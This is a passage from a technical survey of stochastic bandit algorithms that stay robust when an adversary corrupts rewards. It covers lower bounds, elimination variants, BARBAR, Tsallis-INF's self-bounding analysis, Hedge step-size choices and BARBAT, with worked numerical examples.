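The first step is to find a period in which the learner rarely tries the arm that looks worse. Suppose arm 1 has mean 1/2 − Δ and arm 2 has mean 1/2, with Δ no larger than 1/6. By assumption, the learner pulls arm 1 at most c log T / Δ² times on average. We can divide the rounds between T^a and T^b into intervals, each ending at three times the round where it began. The number of intervals and the limit on pulls of arm 1 are both proportional to log T, so at least one interval must contain, on average, no more than a constant number of those pulls, however large T is. This interval starts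 at some round C and ends at round 3C.

In the corrupted problem, arm 1 is the better arm, with a clean mean of 1/2 + Δ. The adversary lowers the arm's observed mean to 1/2 − Δ for the first C rounds, then does nothing. It does not have to react to the learner's choices. Up to round C, the observed rewards have the same distribution as in the original problem. After that, the learner can detect the difference only by pulling arm 1, which it rarely does before round 3C. With constant probability, the few rewards it gets from arm 1 are similar enough to the earlier ones that it keeps choosing arm 2.

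On the observed rewards, the learner gains about ΔC over the first C rounds, because it mostly chooses arm 2 while arm 1 appears worse. It then loses about 2ΔC over the next 2C rounds. After allowing for chance, its regret at the end is at least about 0.8ΔC. On the clean rewards, the learner loses about 3ΔC, because arm 1 was better from the beginning and the learner chose arm 2 in nearly all of the first 3C rounds.

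The constant probability in the theorem can be extremely small. With T = 1,000,000, a = 1/4 and b = 3/4, there are six intervals. If Δ is 1/6 and the learner pulls arm 1 about 240 times, close to the minimum for a good learner, one of the intervals contains at most 40 of those pulls on average. The proof then guarantees a probability of only ½ × (½)^80, or about 1 in 10^24. The true probability is higher, because the calculation assumes the least favourable result from every pull. Still, the theorem mainly describes how regret must grow with corruption, whereas the attacks on UCB and elimination work almost every time.

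Learners that accept somewhat higher regret on stochastic rewards still have this problem. Lykouris and colleagues extend the result to learners whose stochastic regret is of order log^(1+s) T, for any s below 1. The probability of failure now shrinks as T grows, but so slowly that the expected regret, counting negative regret as zero, is still almost of order T^a.

The theorem shows that regret of order C is unavoidable, but this is much less than the linear regret that UCB and elimination can suffer. It does not rule out a learner that has nearly logarithmic regret on clean data and whose extra regret against a weak adversary is only proportional to the corruption.

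## The first algorithms built to tolerate corruption (2018–2019)

Lykouris and colleagues introduced the first algorithms designed to withstand a weak adversary in the same paper in which they attacked active arm elimination. Gupta and colleagues improved on these algorithms a year later. All of them are modified versions of elimination. They differ in how they prevent a few corrupted rewards from determining whether an arm is eliminated, and in whether the learner has to know the total corruption in advance.

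### Wider intervals for a known budget

Suppose the learner knows a number C that the total corruption C_max will not exceed. Over n pulls of an arm, the adversary can then move the arm's average by at most C/n. Lykouris and colleagues add this amount to the half-width of the arm's confidence interval, which becomes

√(log(2KT/δ)/n) + C/n.

The first term accounts for random noise and the second for corruption. With probability at least 1 − δ, every arm's true mean stays inside its interval for the whole run, whatever the adversary does, so the learner never drops the best arm. Every arm's interval includes the full C/n because the adversary could have targeted any of them.

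In the earlier example, with means of 0.9 and 0.6 and a million rounds, the adversary erased about 198 clicks and made plain elimination drop the better arm after 220 pulls. Now let the learner allow for C = 250. After 220 pulls, each half-width is 0.30 + 1.14 = 1.44. The two averages are still 0.6 apart, but the intervals overlap, so the learner keeps both arms. The adversary has spent its whole budget by about the 278th pull of the better arm. From then on that arm's average is about 0.9 − 250/n, and the learner drops the worse arm once

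0.3 − 250/n > 2√(19.8/n) + 500/n.

This takes about 4,490 pulls of each arm. Clean regret is therefore about 1,350, compared with 299,900 for plain elimination under attack.

This protection increases regret even if nobody attacks, because the learner still has to wait for the C/n terms to shrink. On clean rewards it pulls the worse arm about 3,400 times instead of 880, which raises its regret from 264 to about 1,020. With C = 2,500, regret on clean rewards is about 6,290. A small C adds less regret but gives little protection. With C = 10, the adversary has to erase about 254 clicks instead of 198.

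Lykouris and colleagues prove a regret bound of order (log(KT/δ) + C)/Δ, summed over the suboptimal arms, and remark that the C/Δ term can be reduced to C because the two terms of the half-width shrink at different rates. An arm needs about log(KT/δ)/Δ² pulls before the first term is small compared with its gap Δ, but only about C/Δ pulls before the second term is. Each pull adds Δ to the regret, so corruption adds only about C per arm.

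The proof counts only alterations that the learner observes, so it also holds against a strong adversary. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024) uses wide intervals to defend against such an adversary.

### A race between fast and slow layers

Lykouris and colleagues removed most of the extra regret on clean rewards by running two copies of elimination, one fast and one slow. In each round, the learner uses the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise, and it updates only the copy it used. It still has to know C to set this probability.

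The adversary has to fix its corruption before the learner draws a copy, so each alteration reaches the slow copy with probability at most 1/C, and the expected total that reaches it is at most 1. The adversary can react to past rounds, so the alterations are not independent, but an inequality that allows for this dependence shows that the total is at most ln(1/δ) + 3 with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.01 that is about 7.6, however large C is. The slow copy's intervals therefore need an extra term of only 2 log(8KT/δ)/n instead of C/n, and the fast copy's intervals need no extra term.

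Whenever the learner drops an arm from the slow copy, it also drops that arm from the fast copy, but not the other way round. If an adversary has made the learner drop the best arm from the fast copy, the learner keeps pulling a worse arm there until the slow copy has enough data to rule that arm out. If that leaves the fast copy with no arms, the learner pulls an arm that is still active in the slow copy.

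Without corruption, regret has the same order as for ordinary elimination. Under corruption, the bound is of order KC log²(KT/δ)/Δ, summed over the suboptimal arms, which can be very large. In the two-arm example with C = 250, an adversary can ruin the fast copy by erasing about 213 clicks at the start. The slow copy needs about 1,450 pulls of each arm to rule out the worse one. The learner uses the slow copy only once in 250 rounds, so this takes about 726,000 rounds, and the learner pulls the worse arm in nearly all of them. Its regret, measured on the uncorrupted rewards, is about 217,000, compared with 1,350 for a learner that uses wide intervals with the same C.

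With C = 2,500, the slow copy gets about 400 rounds in the entire run and never rules out the worse arm. But if nobody attacks, the same learner's regret is only about 340, compared with 6,290 for wide intervals. The two-copy design suits someone who expects clean rewards and has a very long run to recover in if they turn out to be corrupted.

Lykouris and colleagues call the full algorithm the multi-layer active arm elimination race. It is budget-agnostic, meaning that it does not need the amount of corruption as an input. It has about log₂ T layers, each a separate copy of elimination with its own averages. In each round, the learner does the following:

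1. It draws a layer ℓ with probability 2^−ℓ, and uses layer 1 in the rare event that it draws none.
2. Among the arms still active in that layer, it pulls the one it has pulled least often there. If the layer is empty, it pulls any active arm from the fastest layer that still has one.
3. It updates the averages in the layer it drew. If one arm's interval there now lies entirely below another's, it drops the lower arm from that layer and from all faster layers.

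With a million rounds there are about 20 layers. The learner uses layer 1 in about half of all rounds, layer 10 about once in 1,024 rounds, and layer 20 about once in the whole run. Suppose the total corruption is 250. On average, up to 125 of it reaches layer 1 and up to 31 reaches layer 3, but less than 1 reaches layer 8, which the learner uses about once in 256 rounds. Every layer's intervals include an extra term of order log(KT log T/δ)/n, large enough to cover the corruption in layer 8 and all slower layers.

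The adversary may cause the learner to drop the best arm in the faster layers, but dropping an arm in one layer never removes it from slower ones. The best arm therefore stays in layer 8, and the learner does not need to know that this is the layer that matters. As data accumulate there, the learner drops the suboptimal arms one by one and removes each from layers 1 to 7 at the same time.

The regret is at most of order

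(KC log(KT/δ) + log T) × log(KT/δ) / Δ,

summed over the suboptimal arms, with probability at least 1 − δ. The part with log T is the cost on clean rewards. There are about log T layers, each with the regret of ordinary elimination, so the bound is a factor of log T worse than UCB's.

The term with KC comes from the layers that are too fast to withstand the corruption. The first layer slow enough to withstand it needs about log(KT/δ)/Δ² pulls of a bad arm to rule that arm out. The learner uses this layer about once every C rounds and rotates among up to K arms there. It may pull the bad arm in every round it spends in faster layers, or about KC times for each pull in the slower layer. Corruption therefore multiplies the usual regret instead of adding to it. Lykouris and colleagues also show that C can be replaced, in each arm's term, by the larger of that arm's total corruption and the best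 arm's, so corrupting a third arm does not raise this amount.

Subsampling works only if the adversary cannot tell which layer is in use. A strong adversary often can, because it sees which arm the learner pulls. If the learner has already dropped an arm from the fast layers, pulling that arm reveals that a slow layer is in use, and the adversary can save its corruption budget for those rounds.

When C is large, the race's bound exceeds the worst possible regret and is therefore uninformative. For this case, Lykouris and colleagues sketch a way to combine the race with SAPO, Auer and Chiang's algorithm for both stochastic and adversarial rewards. The learner replaces the slowest layers with SAPO and runs it with probability T^−a, where a is a constant below 1/2. Ignoring logarithms, pseudo-regret then grows at most in proportion to C as long as C is at most T^a, and never exceeds T^(a+1/2).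 With a million rounds and a = 1/4, the proportional bound holds for C up to about 32, and pseudo-regret is at most on the order of 32,000 for any C.

*Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (2023) carries the layers over to problems with infinitely many arms, where similar arms have similar mean rewards.

### BARBAR

Gupta and colleagues' algorithm BARBAR (Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse) is also budget-agnostic, but its bound adds a corruption term to the usual regret instead of multiplying the two. The learner never drops an arm for good. It divides the run into epochs of growing length and uses the results of each epoch to decide how often to pull each arm in the next. Every arm starts with an estimated gap of 1. In epoch m, the learner does the following.

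1. It sets a target of λ/(estimated gap)² pulls for each arm, where λ = 1,024 ln(8K log₂ T/δ). The length of the epoch is the sum of these targets.
2. In each round of the epoch, it draws an arm at random, with probability equal to the arm's target divided by the length of the epoch.
3. At the end, it divides each arm's total observed reward in this epoch by the arm's target, which gives an estimated mean.
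4. It subtracts a sixteenth of each arm's old estimated gap from the arm's estimated mean. The highest result is a cautious estimate of the best mean.
5. It sets each arm's new estimated gap to this best mean minus the arm's own estimated mean, or to 2^−m if that is larger. It then discards the epoch's rewards and starts the next epoch.

The arm that looks best gets the smallest estimated gap the rule allows, so its target in epoch m is λ4^(m−1) pulls. An arm with a true gap of 0.3 gets about 11λ pulls in every epoch once the estimates have settled. These pulls never stop, though they make up a shrinking share of the total as epochs grow longer. The algorithm therefore keeps sampling a good arm after a bad epoch and can correct its estimate of the arm's mean.

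With probability at least 1 − δ, clean pseudo-regret is at most of order

KC_max + the sum over suboptimal arms of (log T / Δ) × log((K/δ) log T).

When the rewards are clean, each suboptimal arm adds about λ/Δ to the regret in every epoch. There are on the order of log T epochs, so the total regret is on the order of log T times the sum of λ/Δ over the suboptimal arms.

Drawing arms at random with fixed probabilities limits the damage in an epoch. Suppose an epoch has 10,000 rounds and the adversary lowers one arm's rewards by a total of 100, spread over the epoch. If the learner pulls that arm half the time, about 50 of the reduction falls on 5,000 pulls. If it pulls the arm once in a hundred rounds, about 1 falls on 100 pulls. The arm's average drops by about 0.01 in both cases. But under UCB or elimination, a few corrupted rewards have a large effect on the average of an arm with few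 pulls. Allowing for chance, Gupta and colleagues bound the error in every estimated mean by twice the epoch's corruption divided by its length, plus a sixteenth of the arm's previous estimated gap.

To hide a gap of Δ, an adversary needs corruption of about Δ times the length of the epoch. In the next epoch, the learner may pull the misjudged arm up to four times for every round of the corrupted epoch. Each pull adds Δ to the regret, so the resulting regret is at most a small multiple of the corruption. The learner then computes new estimates from new rewards, so an adversary who wants to cause a longer mistake has to corrupt a longer epoch, which takes proportionally more corruption.

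The old corruption still has some effect, because the old estimated gaps determine the next epoch's targets and the cautious adjustment in step 4. In the proof, this effect on the estimated gaps shrinks by a factor of 8 with each epoch, while the maximum number of pulls grows by a factor of 4. The extra regret from any one corrupted epoch therefore halves with each epoch that follows, and its total stays proportional to the corruption.

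The factor K comes from BARBAR itself, not from a loose proof, because a single corrupted epoch can make every bad arm look good. Gupta and colleagues give an example with one arm that always pays 1 and K − 1 arms that always pay 0. On clean rewards, the learner spends most of each late epoch on the good arm. If the adversary sets that arm's reward to 0 for one entire late epoch, C_max equals the epoch's length and all arms look the same. Each arm then gets about 4C_max pulls in the next epoch, which makes that epoch K times as long as it would otherwise have been. Its regret is about 4(K − 1)C_max, or 36C_max with ten arms.

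Even so, BARBAR's bound is much better than the race's. With ten arms, nine of them with a gap of 0.2, and C = 1,000, BARBAR's corruption term is 10,000, ignoring constants. The race's is 450,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is more than the 200,000 a learner would lose by pulling a bad arm in all of a million rounds.

Gupta and colleagues compare the two bounds for the hard case in which every gap equals √(K/T). BARBAR's bound has the best possible order, √(KT), up to logarithmic factors, as long as C_max is at most about √(T/K). The race's bound is of order K^1.5 × C√T. With ten arms and a million rounds, √(KT) is about 3,160. BARBAR's corruption term reaches that level at a corruption of about 316, while the race's bound is ten times that level at a corruption of 1.

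This compares guarantees, not likely losses. With gaps this small, even a learner that pulled a bad arm in every round would have a clean pseudo-regret of only √(KT). UCB and elimination risk clean regret proportional to T only when the gaps do not shrink as T grows.

### Constants and simulations

The order of a bound leaves out constants, and BARBAR's are very large. Lu, Wang and Zhang (2021) worked them out from the original proof in *Stochastic Graphical Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*. The corruption term is 2,048KC_max, and the other term has a leading factor of 2,097,152. In the two-arm example, the bound exceeds one billion, although no learner can lose more than 300,000.

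BARBAR is also slow with the published value of λ, which is about 10,600 in that example. The first epoch lasts about 21,000 rounds. The attack that ruined plain elimination would move an estimated mean by only about 0.01 in that time, so BARBAR withstands it. But the learner pulls the worse arm about 294,000 times in a million rounds even without an attack, which gives a regret of about 88,000. Exp3's guarantee limits regret to about 1,670 in the same problem, or 2,170 with a corruption of 250.

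Lu and colleagues also found a flaw in the proof. BARBAR divides an arm's total reward by its target number of pulls, so an arm pulled more often than its target can have an estimated mean above 1. Estimated gaps can then exceed 1 too, which the proof does not allow. They fixed this by dividing by the actual number of pulls, and used a sharper inequality to reduce λ. Their algorithm, Elise, is designed for problems in which pulling one arm also reveals the rewards of some others, which include ordinary bandits as a special case. It lowers the leading factor to 3,731.

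With ten arms, nine of which have a gap of 0.2, no corruption and δ = 0.01, BARBAR's proven regret bound falls below Exp3's only after about 10²⁰ rounds, and Elise's only after about 2 × 10¹⁴. At this stage, the advantage of a logarithmic guarantee is therefore purely asymptotic. Proven bounds can be far above actual regret, so these figures do not show which algorithm would do better in practice.

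Lu and colleagues simulated UCB, BARBAR and Elise for two million rounds with five and with ten arms. They set the best arm's reward to 0 whenever the learner was about to observe it, until the total corruption reached about 14,500. UCB had the highest regret and Elise the lowest. Because this adversary responds to the learner's current choice, it is closer to a strong adversary than to the weak one the theorems assume, so BARBAR did better than UCB even outside the conditions of its guarantee.

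Liu, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits*, compared BARBAR with the two-copy race over 100,000 rounds, with a total corruption of 3,000 starting a quarter of the way through. The race had lower average regret with six arms (about 1,470, against 2,010 for BARBAR), but higher average regret with thirty (about 12,700, against 10,700). In a similar run with nine arms and a corruption of 2,000, BARBAR's regret rose sharply after the corrupted rounds, as expected, since it spends the next epoch acting on bad estimates.

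The large difference between the two bounds does not appear in these averages. One possible reason is the timing, since the race is most vulnerable to corruption at the start, before the fast copy has collected much data. Another is that the simulations cannot have used BARBAR's published λ, because with thirty arms the first epoch would have lasted longer than the whole run.

### Why clean regret must grow with the corruption

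All of these algorithms suffer a loss proportional to C_max, which no algorithm can avoid. Lykouris and colleagues show this with essentially the same example that Amir and colleagues later used for experts. Two arms with a gap of 1 look identical for the first C rounds, so the learner has to guess between them and loses C/2.

A smaller gap does not help the learner, because it reduces the loss per round but lets the adversary hide the gap for correspondingly longer. If two advertisements have click rates of 0.9 and 0.6, the adversary can make both appear to have a rate of 0.6 by erasing a third of the better one's clicks at random. This uses 0.3 of its budget per round on average, so a budget of 300 lasts for about 1,000 rounds. The learner loses 0.3 in about half of those rounds, or about 150 in total, which is again half the budget.

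This argument applies to every learner, including one that knows C and one with high regret on clean rewards, whereas the lower bound from the previous section covers only learners with nearly logarithmic regret. But the argument applies only to clean regret. If regret is measured on observed rewards, the first C rounds add no regret, because both arms give the same observed reward.

Gupta and colleagues use a slightly different example to explain how Exp3 can keep its observed regret to order √T at any level of corruption, even though clean regret must grow with C_max. One arm always pays 1 and the other always pays 0, but in each round the adversary swaps the two rewards with probability 1/2, so the learner cannot tell the arms apart. On average, the learner earns 1/2 less than the better arm in rounds without a swap and 1/2 more in rounds with one, so its observed regret is close to 0,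 while its clean regret is about T/2.

The race's bound is on observed regret, while BARBAR's is on clean regret. The two measures differ by at most 2C_max, and both bounds already contain a larger multiple of C_max, so converting either bound to the other measure changes only the constants.

Between the unavoidable loss of order C_max and BARBAR's bound there remained a factor of K. Gupta and colleagues left open whether a budget-agnostic learner could remove it in general, but they showed that several kinds of extra knowledge are enough:

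- If the learner knows C, it can use elimination in epochs of at least order C rounds and give the extra rounds to the arm that looks best. The corruption is then too thinly spread to cause a wrong elimination.
- If the learner knows the smallest gap, it can give every arm except the last epoch's winner a fixed number of pulls. Corruption can then promote only one bad arm at a time.
- If all the corruption falls in the first C rounds, the learner can restart ordinary elimination at rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, without knowing C. Any mistake caused by the corruption is gone by round 2C.

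*Simple combinatorial algorithms for combinatorial bandits* (Xu and Li, 2021) and later *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) removed the factor K without any such knowledge. Hu and Chen did this by fixing the epoch lengths in advance so that an adversary cannot lengthen them.

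## Tighter bounds when corruption is fixed before the arm is drawn (2019–2025)

The algorithms in the previous section start from elimination, which relies on random rewards, and add protection against corruption. Another approach starts with algorithms like Exp3, which work for arbitrary rewards. Against a weak adversary, their clean regret is at most R_T + 2C_max, so they already tolerate corruption, but R_T is of order √T even when almost all the rewards are random. Zimmert and Seldin overcame this with Tsallis-INF, whose pseudo-regret has the best possible order for both stochastic and arbitrary rewards. It does not test which kind of rewards it is receiving, and it does not need to know T or the amount of corruption.

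### Tsallis-INF

Exp3 and Tsallis-INF both belong to a family of methods called follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL). The learner keeps an estimated total loss L_i for each arm, computed as in Exp3. If it always chose the arm with the lowest total, an adversary could predict its choices, and it would learn nothing more about the other arms. It therefore chooses the probabilities p_1, …, p_K that minimise

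p_1L_1 + … + p_KL_K + (1/η_t) × regulariser,

where η_t is the learning rate in round t and the regulariser is a function of the probabilities that is lowest when they are all equal. Exp3 uses the sum of p_i ln p_i, which leads to its exponential weights. Tsallis-INF uses −4 times the sum of √p_i, a form of what physicists call Tsallis entropy, with η_t = 2/√t. The minimum is then at

p_i = 4 / (η_t(L_i − x))²,

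where x is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It has no simple formula, but a standard numerical method finds it in a few steps.

On clean rewards, an arm with gap Δ trails the best arm by about Δt after t rounds. The formula then gives a probability of roughly 1/(Δ²t) of pulling that arm, so an arm with a gap of 0.3 gets about one pull in 900 around round 10,000. Over T rounds these probabilities sum to about log T / Δ² pulls, which add about log T / Δ to the regret, the same order as UCB. Zimmert and Seldin show that other members of the Tsallis family reach this rate only if the regulariser depends on the gaps, which the learner does not know. In their simulations with average losses near 1/2, Tsallis-INF did much better than UCB and Exp3 and only slightly worse than Thompson sampling.

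### How the regret limits itself

That calculation assumes the estimated losses are accurate, but corruption can make them inaccurate. The actual proof avoids this assumption by combining an upper and a lower bound on the same regret.

Let p_{t,i} be the average probability with which the learner chooses arm i in round t. Leaving out smaller terms, Zimmert and Seldin show that for any rewards a weak adversary can produce,

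observed regret ≤ c × sum of √(p_{t,i} / t),

where c is a small constant and the sum covers all rounds and all suboptimal arms. Without further information, this sum could be as large as order √(KT).

If the rewards are stochastic apart from the corruption, there is also a lower bound. Clean pseudo-regret is the sum of Δ_i p_{t,i}, and observed regret cannot be more than 2C_max below it:

observed regret ≥ sum of Δ_i p_{t,i} − 2C_max.

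Now take any λ between 0 and 1, multiply the upper bound by 1 + λ, and subtract λ times the lower bound. The result is

observed regret ≤ sum of [(1 + λ)c√(p_{t,i} / t) − λΔ_i p_{t,i}] + 2λC_max.

An expression of the form a√p − bp is never larger than a²/4b, whatever p is. Each bracket is therefore at most c²/(λΔ_i t). The values of 1/t add up to about log T, so, writing S for the sum of log T / Δ_i over the suboptimal arms,

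observed regret ≤ c²S/λ + 2λC_max.

With λ = 1 this is c²S + 2C_max, which is of order S as long as C_max is not much larger than S. When there is more corruption, λ = c√(S / 2C_max) makes the two terms equal and gives 2c√(2C_max S). In both cases observed regret is at most of order

S + √(C_max S).

Zimmert and Seldin call this the self-bounding property of regret. For regret to reach order √T on nearly random rewards, the learner would have to choose bad arms often. But every such choice adds Δ_i to the regret, and the total would soon exceed the upper bound.

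A few corrupted rewards can invalidate UCB's proof but not this one, because here the upper bound holds for any rewards and corruption weakens the lower bound by only 2C_max. The proof requires the adversary to corrupt the rewards before the arm is drawn, since otherwise the upper bound can fail.

With Zimmert and Seldin's constants, the bound is useful at realistic sizes. In the earlier example with two arms, a gap of 0.3 and a million rounds, it limits regret to about 290 on clean rewards. With C_max = 250, observed regret is at most about 740, so clean regret is at most about 1,240. Elimination with intervals widened for C = 250 had a clean regret of about 1,350 with an attack and 1,020 without one, and it required C as an input.

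The upper bound has to leave out the best arm, because an arm drawn with probability close to 1 in every round would by itself add a term of order √T. Zimmert and Seldin could leave out only one arm, so their theorem assumes a unique best arm. They suspected the assumption was unnecessary, and Ito reports that a separate 2021 analysis removed it for Tsallis-INF.

The regret stays logarithmic only if the corruption is logarithmic too. In Seldin and Slivkins's moderately contaminated regime, the adversary's budget grows in proportion to t, so √(C_max S) is of order √(T log T). EXP3++ has polylogarithmic regret in that regime. Zimmert and Seldin say their earlier proof of a similar result for Tsallis-INF was incorrect, and they leave open whether the result holds.

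*Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (Masoudian and Seldin, 2021) replaced the factor log T with smaller logarithms. The logarithm in the corruption term shrinks as corruption grows. With ten arms, nine of them with a gap of 0.2, a million rounds and C_max = 1,000, the corruption term falls from √(C_max S), which is about 790, to about 490, ignoring constants.

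### Why observed regret can grow more slowly than the corruption

A bound of order √(C_max S) on observed regret is consistent with the rule that clean regret must grow in proportion to C_max, because arms that look identical add nothing to observed regret.

An adversary who wants high observed regret should therefore shrink the gap without closing it. Ito used this idea to prove a lower bound. Suppose there are ten arms, the best arm leads all the others by 0.2, and the adversary has a budget of 1,000. It can reduce the lead to about 0.045 for roughly 5,000 rounds, which is about how long a learner needs to identify the best arm at that gap. Each wrong choice then adds 0.045 to the regret on the observed rewards and 0.2 to the regret on the clean rewards. Over 5,000 wrong choices, observed regret grows by about 224 and clean regret by 1,000, which equals the adversary's budget.

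Ito showed that no bandit algorithm can guarantee observed regret below order K/Δ + √(C_max K/Δ), unless the run is so short that √(KT) is smaller. Tsallis-INF's upper bound is within a factor of log T of this lower bound, and Ito conjectures that the lower bound, rather than the upper bound, can be improved.

Ito also compared the two measures. Since √(C_max S) is at most the average of C_max and S, a bound of order S + √(C_max S) on observed regret implies one of order S + C_max on clean regret. The converse does not hold, so the bound on observed regret is stronger. But an operator who cares only about clean rewards gains nothing from the square root. For that operator, the relevant guarantee is S + C_max for Tsallis-INF and KC_max plus a term of order log² T for BARBAR.

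Lykouris and colleagues' lower bound for learners with logarithmic regret is harder to reconcile with this one, because it also concerns observed rewards and grows in proportion to C. But it applies to realised regret, which can be high in some runs of Tsallis-INF even when pseudo-regret is low, because pseudo-regret averages those runs with others in which regret is negative.

### When the learner sees every reward

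The standard algorithm for the experts problem with N experts is Hedge, also called multiplicative weights. It is Exp3 without the division step, since the learner has no missing losses to estimate. Amir and colleagues proved that when the step size η_t falls as √(log N / t), Hedge's clean pseudo-regret is at most of order log N / Δ + C_max, where Δ is the smallest gap. The learner does not need to know Δ or C_max. The bound does not grow with T, because a learner that sees every reward never has to choose an expert to find out that it is bad.

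The argument is short if the learner knows Δ and uses a fixed step size η. A standard bound for Hedge limits observed regret to log N / η, plus η times the sum of squared differences between each expert's observed loss and the best expert's, weighted by the learner's probabilities. No squared difference exceeds 1, and choosing a suboptimal expert costs at least Δ, so the weighted sum is at most the clean regret divided by Δ. Going from observed to clean regret adds 2C_max. With η = Δ/2, this becomes

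clean regret ≤ 2 log N / Δ + 2C_max + ½ × clean regret,

and therefore clean regret is at most 4 log N / Δ + 4C_max. This is again a self-bounding argument, and corruption appears in it only as an added term.

Ito later proved that the observed regret of the same kind of Hedge is of order log N / Δ + √(C_max log N / Δ), and that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Ito regards this result as the first theoretical evidence that Hedge is more robust than follow-the-leader, which always chooses the expert with the lowest total loss so far.

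#### Two versions of Hedge

Hedge with a changing step size comes in two versions. They differ only in how they weight past losses:

- FTRL multiplies an expert's whole running total by the current step size, so the weight is exp(−η_t × total loss).
- Online mirror descent multiplies each loss by the step size of the round in which it occurred, so the weight is exp(−(η_1ℓ_1 + η_2ℓ_2 + …)), where ℓ_s is the expert's loss in round s.

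With a constant step size they are the same algorithm. With a falling one, mirror descent permanently gives more weight to early losses.

Amir and colleagues consider two experts with a gap of Δ. In the first C rounds, the adversary shows a loss of 1 for the better expert and 0 for the other. With Δ = 0.1 and C = 100, the better expert is 100 behind under FTRL after the attack. It catches up by 0.1 per round, so it draws level around round 1,100, when the learner's clean regret is about 110. Mirror descent with steps proportional to 1/√t gives early losses more weight, so the better expert draws level only around round 12,100, when the clean regret is about 1,210. The regret is roughly C under FTRL and C/Δ under mirror descent.

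The proof confirms the order C/Δ for mirror descent, unless the gap Δ is exponentially small in √C. It assumes that the learner chooses its step sizes without using C or Δ. In Amir and colleagues' simulations, mirror descent did better than the other algorithm on clean losses but much worse under corruption.

On clean random losses, mirror descent's regret guarantee is larger than FTRL's only by factors logarithmic in 1/Δ and log N, so performance on clean data is a poor guide to tolerance of corruption. Their worst-case regret does differ, however. Amir and colleagues cite a case, found by Orabona and Pál, in which mirror descent has linear regret while FTRL guarantees regret of order √T.

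If two learners have the same regret bound R_T for all reward sequences, both are guaranteed clean regret of at most R_T + 2C_max. Their clean regret can still differ greatly below that bound. For example, Exp3 and Tsallis-INF both have worst-case regret of about √(KT), up to a logarithmic factor, but only Tsallis-INF reduces regret to order S + C_max when rewards are nearly random.

The choice of step size also matters when an expert is dishonest. *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (2020) considers two experts, one of whom tries to maximise the learner's loss by deciding in each round, based on the history, whether to tell the truth. An adaptive version of multiplicative weights can resist this expert, but the ordinary version cannot.

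### How widely the argument applies

Self-bounding works for many algorithms besides Tsallis-INF and Hedge. Ito proved a general version for learners whose regret on arbitrary losses is at most √(A × N_bad) + B, where N_bad is the number of rounds in which the learner is expected to choose a suboptimal action. On corrupted stochastic losses, observed regret is then at most

A/Δ + B + √(A(B + C_max)/Δ).

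*Adversarially Robust Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm with Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds* (Ito, Tsuchiya and Honda, 2022) notes that if self-bounding gives regret of order R on clean rewards, it typically gives R + √(C_max R) under corruption. Lowering regret on clean rewards therefore also reduces the effect of corruption on observed regret.

Their own algorithm lowers R when rewards vary little. If one advertisement has a click rate of 5% and another 3%, the gap is 0.02 and the variance of the worse one is about 0.03, far below the maximum of 0.25. For long runs, their bound is then about 12 log T, compared with 106 log T for the better version of Tsallis-INF. However, their bound for arbitrary rewards is larger by a factor of √(log T).

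### BARBAT

Hu and Chen point out that FTRL methods require the learner to solve an optimisation problem in every round and are hard to adapt to settings where several learners work in parallel or results arrive in batches. Their algorithm BARBAT (Bad Arms get Recourse, Best Arm gets Trust) instead modifies BARBAR to remove the factor K from its corruption term.

BARBAR's epoch lengths depend on its estimated gaps, which an adversary can influence. BARBAT fixes the lengths in advance, at about Kλ_m·4^(m−1) rounds for epoch m, where λ_m grows slowly with m. Each arm still gets λ_m/(estimated gap)² pulls, except the arm that had the highest average in the previous epoch, which gets all the remaining rounds.

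Each epoch in BARBAT is between 4 and 14/3 times as long as the one before, whatever the adversary does. In Gupta and colleagues' ten-arm example, the adversary hides the good arm for one epoch, and BARBAR loses about 36C_max in the next. BARBAT loses less than 5C_max because its next epoch is less than five times as long as the corrupted one.

The new rule creates a different risk, since the arm that gets all the remaining rounds may be a bad one. Hu and Chen therefore make the estimates more reliable as epochs get longer, so that the accepted probability of error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the epoch. This also means that the learner does not have to know T. Expected clean regret is at most of order

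C_max + the sum over suboptimal arms of log T × log(KT) / Δ_i + K log(1/Δ) log(K/Δ) / Δ,

where Δ is the smallest gap.

In the example with ten arms and C_max = 1,000, BARBAT reduces the corruption term from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants. But the middle term of its bound is about 10,000, compared with about 620 for Tsallis-INF. BARBAT thus has the right dependence on corruption but still has an extra factor of about log T on clean rewards. Hu and Chen leave removing this factor to future work.

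The constants are again large. With the values in an early version of the paper, the first three epochs of the ten-arm example last about 970,000 rounds. The learner chooses almost uniformly at random during these epochs because it does not act on estimated gaps below 1/4 until the fourth. Its regret by then is about 175,000, whereas the regret bound for Tsallis-INF over a million uncorrupted rounds is about 3,100.

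The version published at NeurIPS, *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025), adds numerical experiments in support of the methods' efficiency. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, a run of 100,000 rounds took 0.74 seconds with BARBAR and 0.78 with Xu and Li's variant of it, but 1,733 seconds with an algorithm based on mirror descent that solves an optimisation problem in every round. For ordinary bandits, a difference this large may reflect the solver more than the method, since Tsallis-INF has to find only one number per round. Hu and Chen see the largest reduction in computation in problems where the learner chooses several arms at once.

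### Simpler rules with logarithmic regret

Liu and colleagues looked for an algorithm that needs as little computation as BARBAR but avoids its extra factor of log T. They analysed SAMBA, which Walton and Denisov had designed for clean rewards. The learner stores only its current probabilities of choosing each arm, which start equal. In each round, it does the following:

1. It identifies the leader, the arm with the highest probability, and draws an arm.
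2. If it drew the leader and received reward r, it lowers every other arm's probability p by αp²r/p_leader, where α is a fixed step size.
3. If it drew another arm, it raises that arm's probability p by αpr.
4. It gives the leader whatever probability is left.

When the best arm leads, these changes lower the probability p of an arm with gap Δ by αΔp² per round on average. The probability therefore shrinks roughly as 1/(αΔt), and the arm's total number of pulls is logarithmic in T. An adversary that changes the rewards by c in one round can shift the average change in p by at most 2αcp², which the normal drift offsets in a number of rounds proportional to c/Δ. Since the learner keeps no record of past rewards, the corruption has no further effect once the probabilities have recovered.

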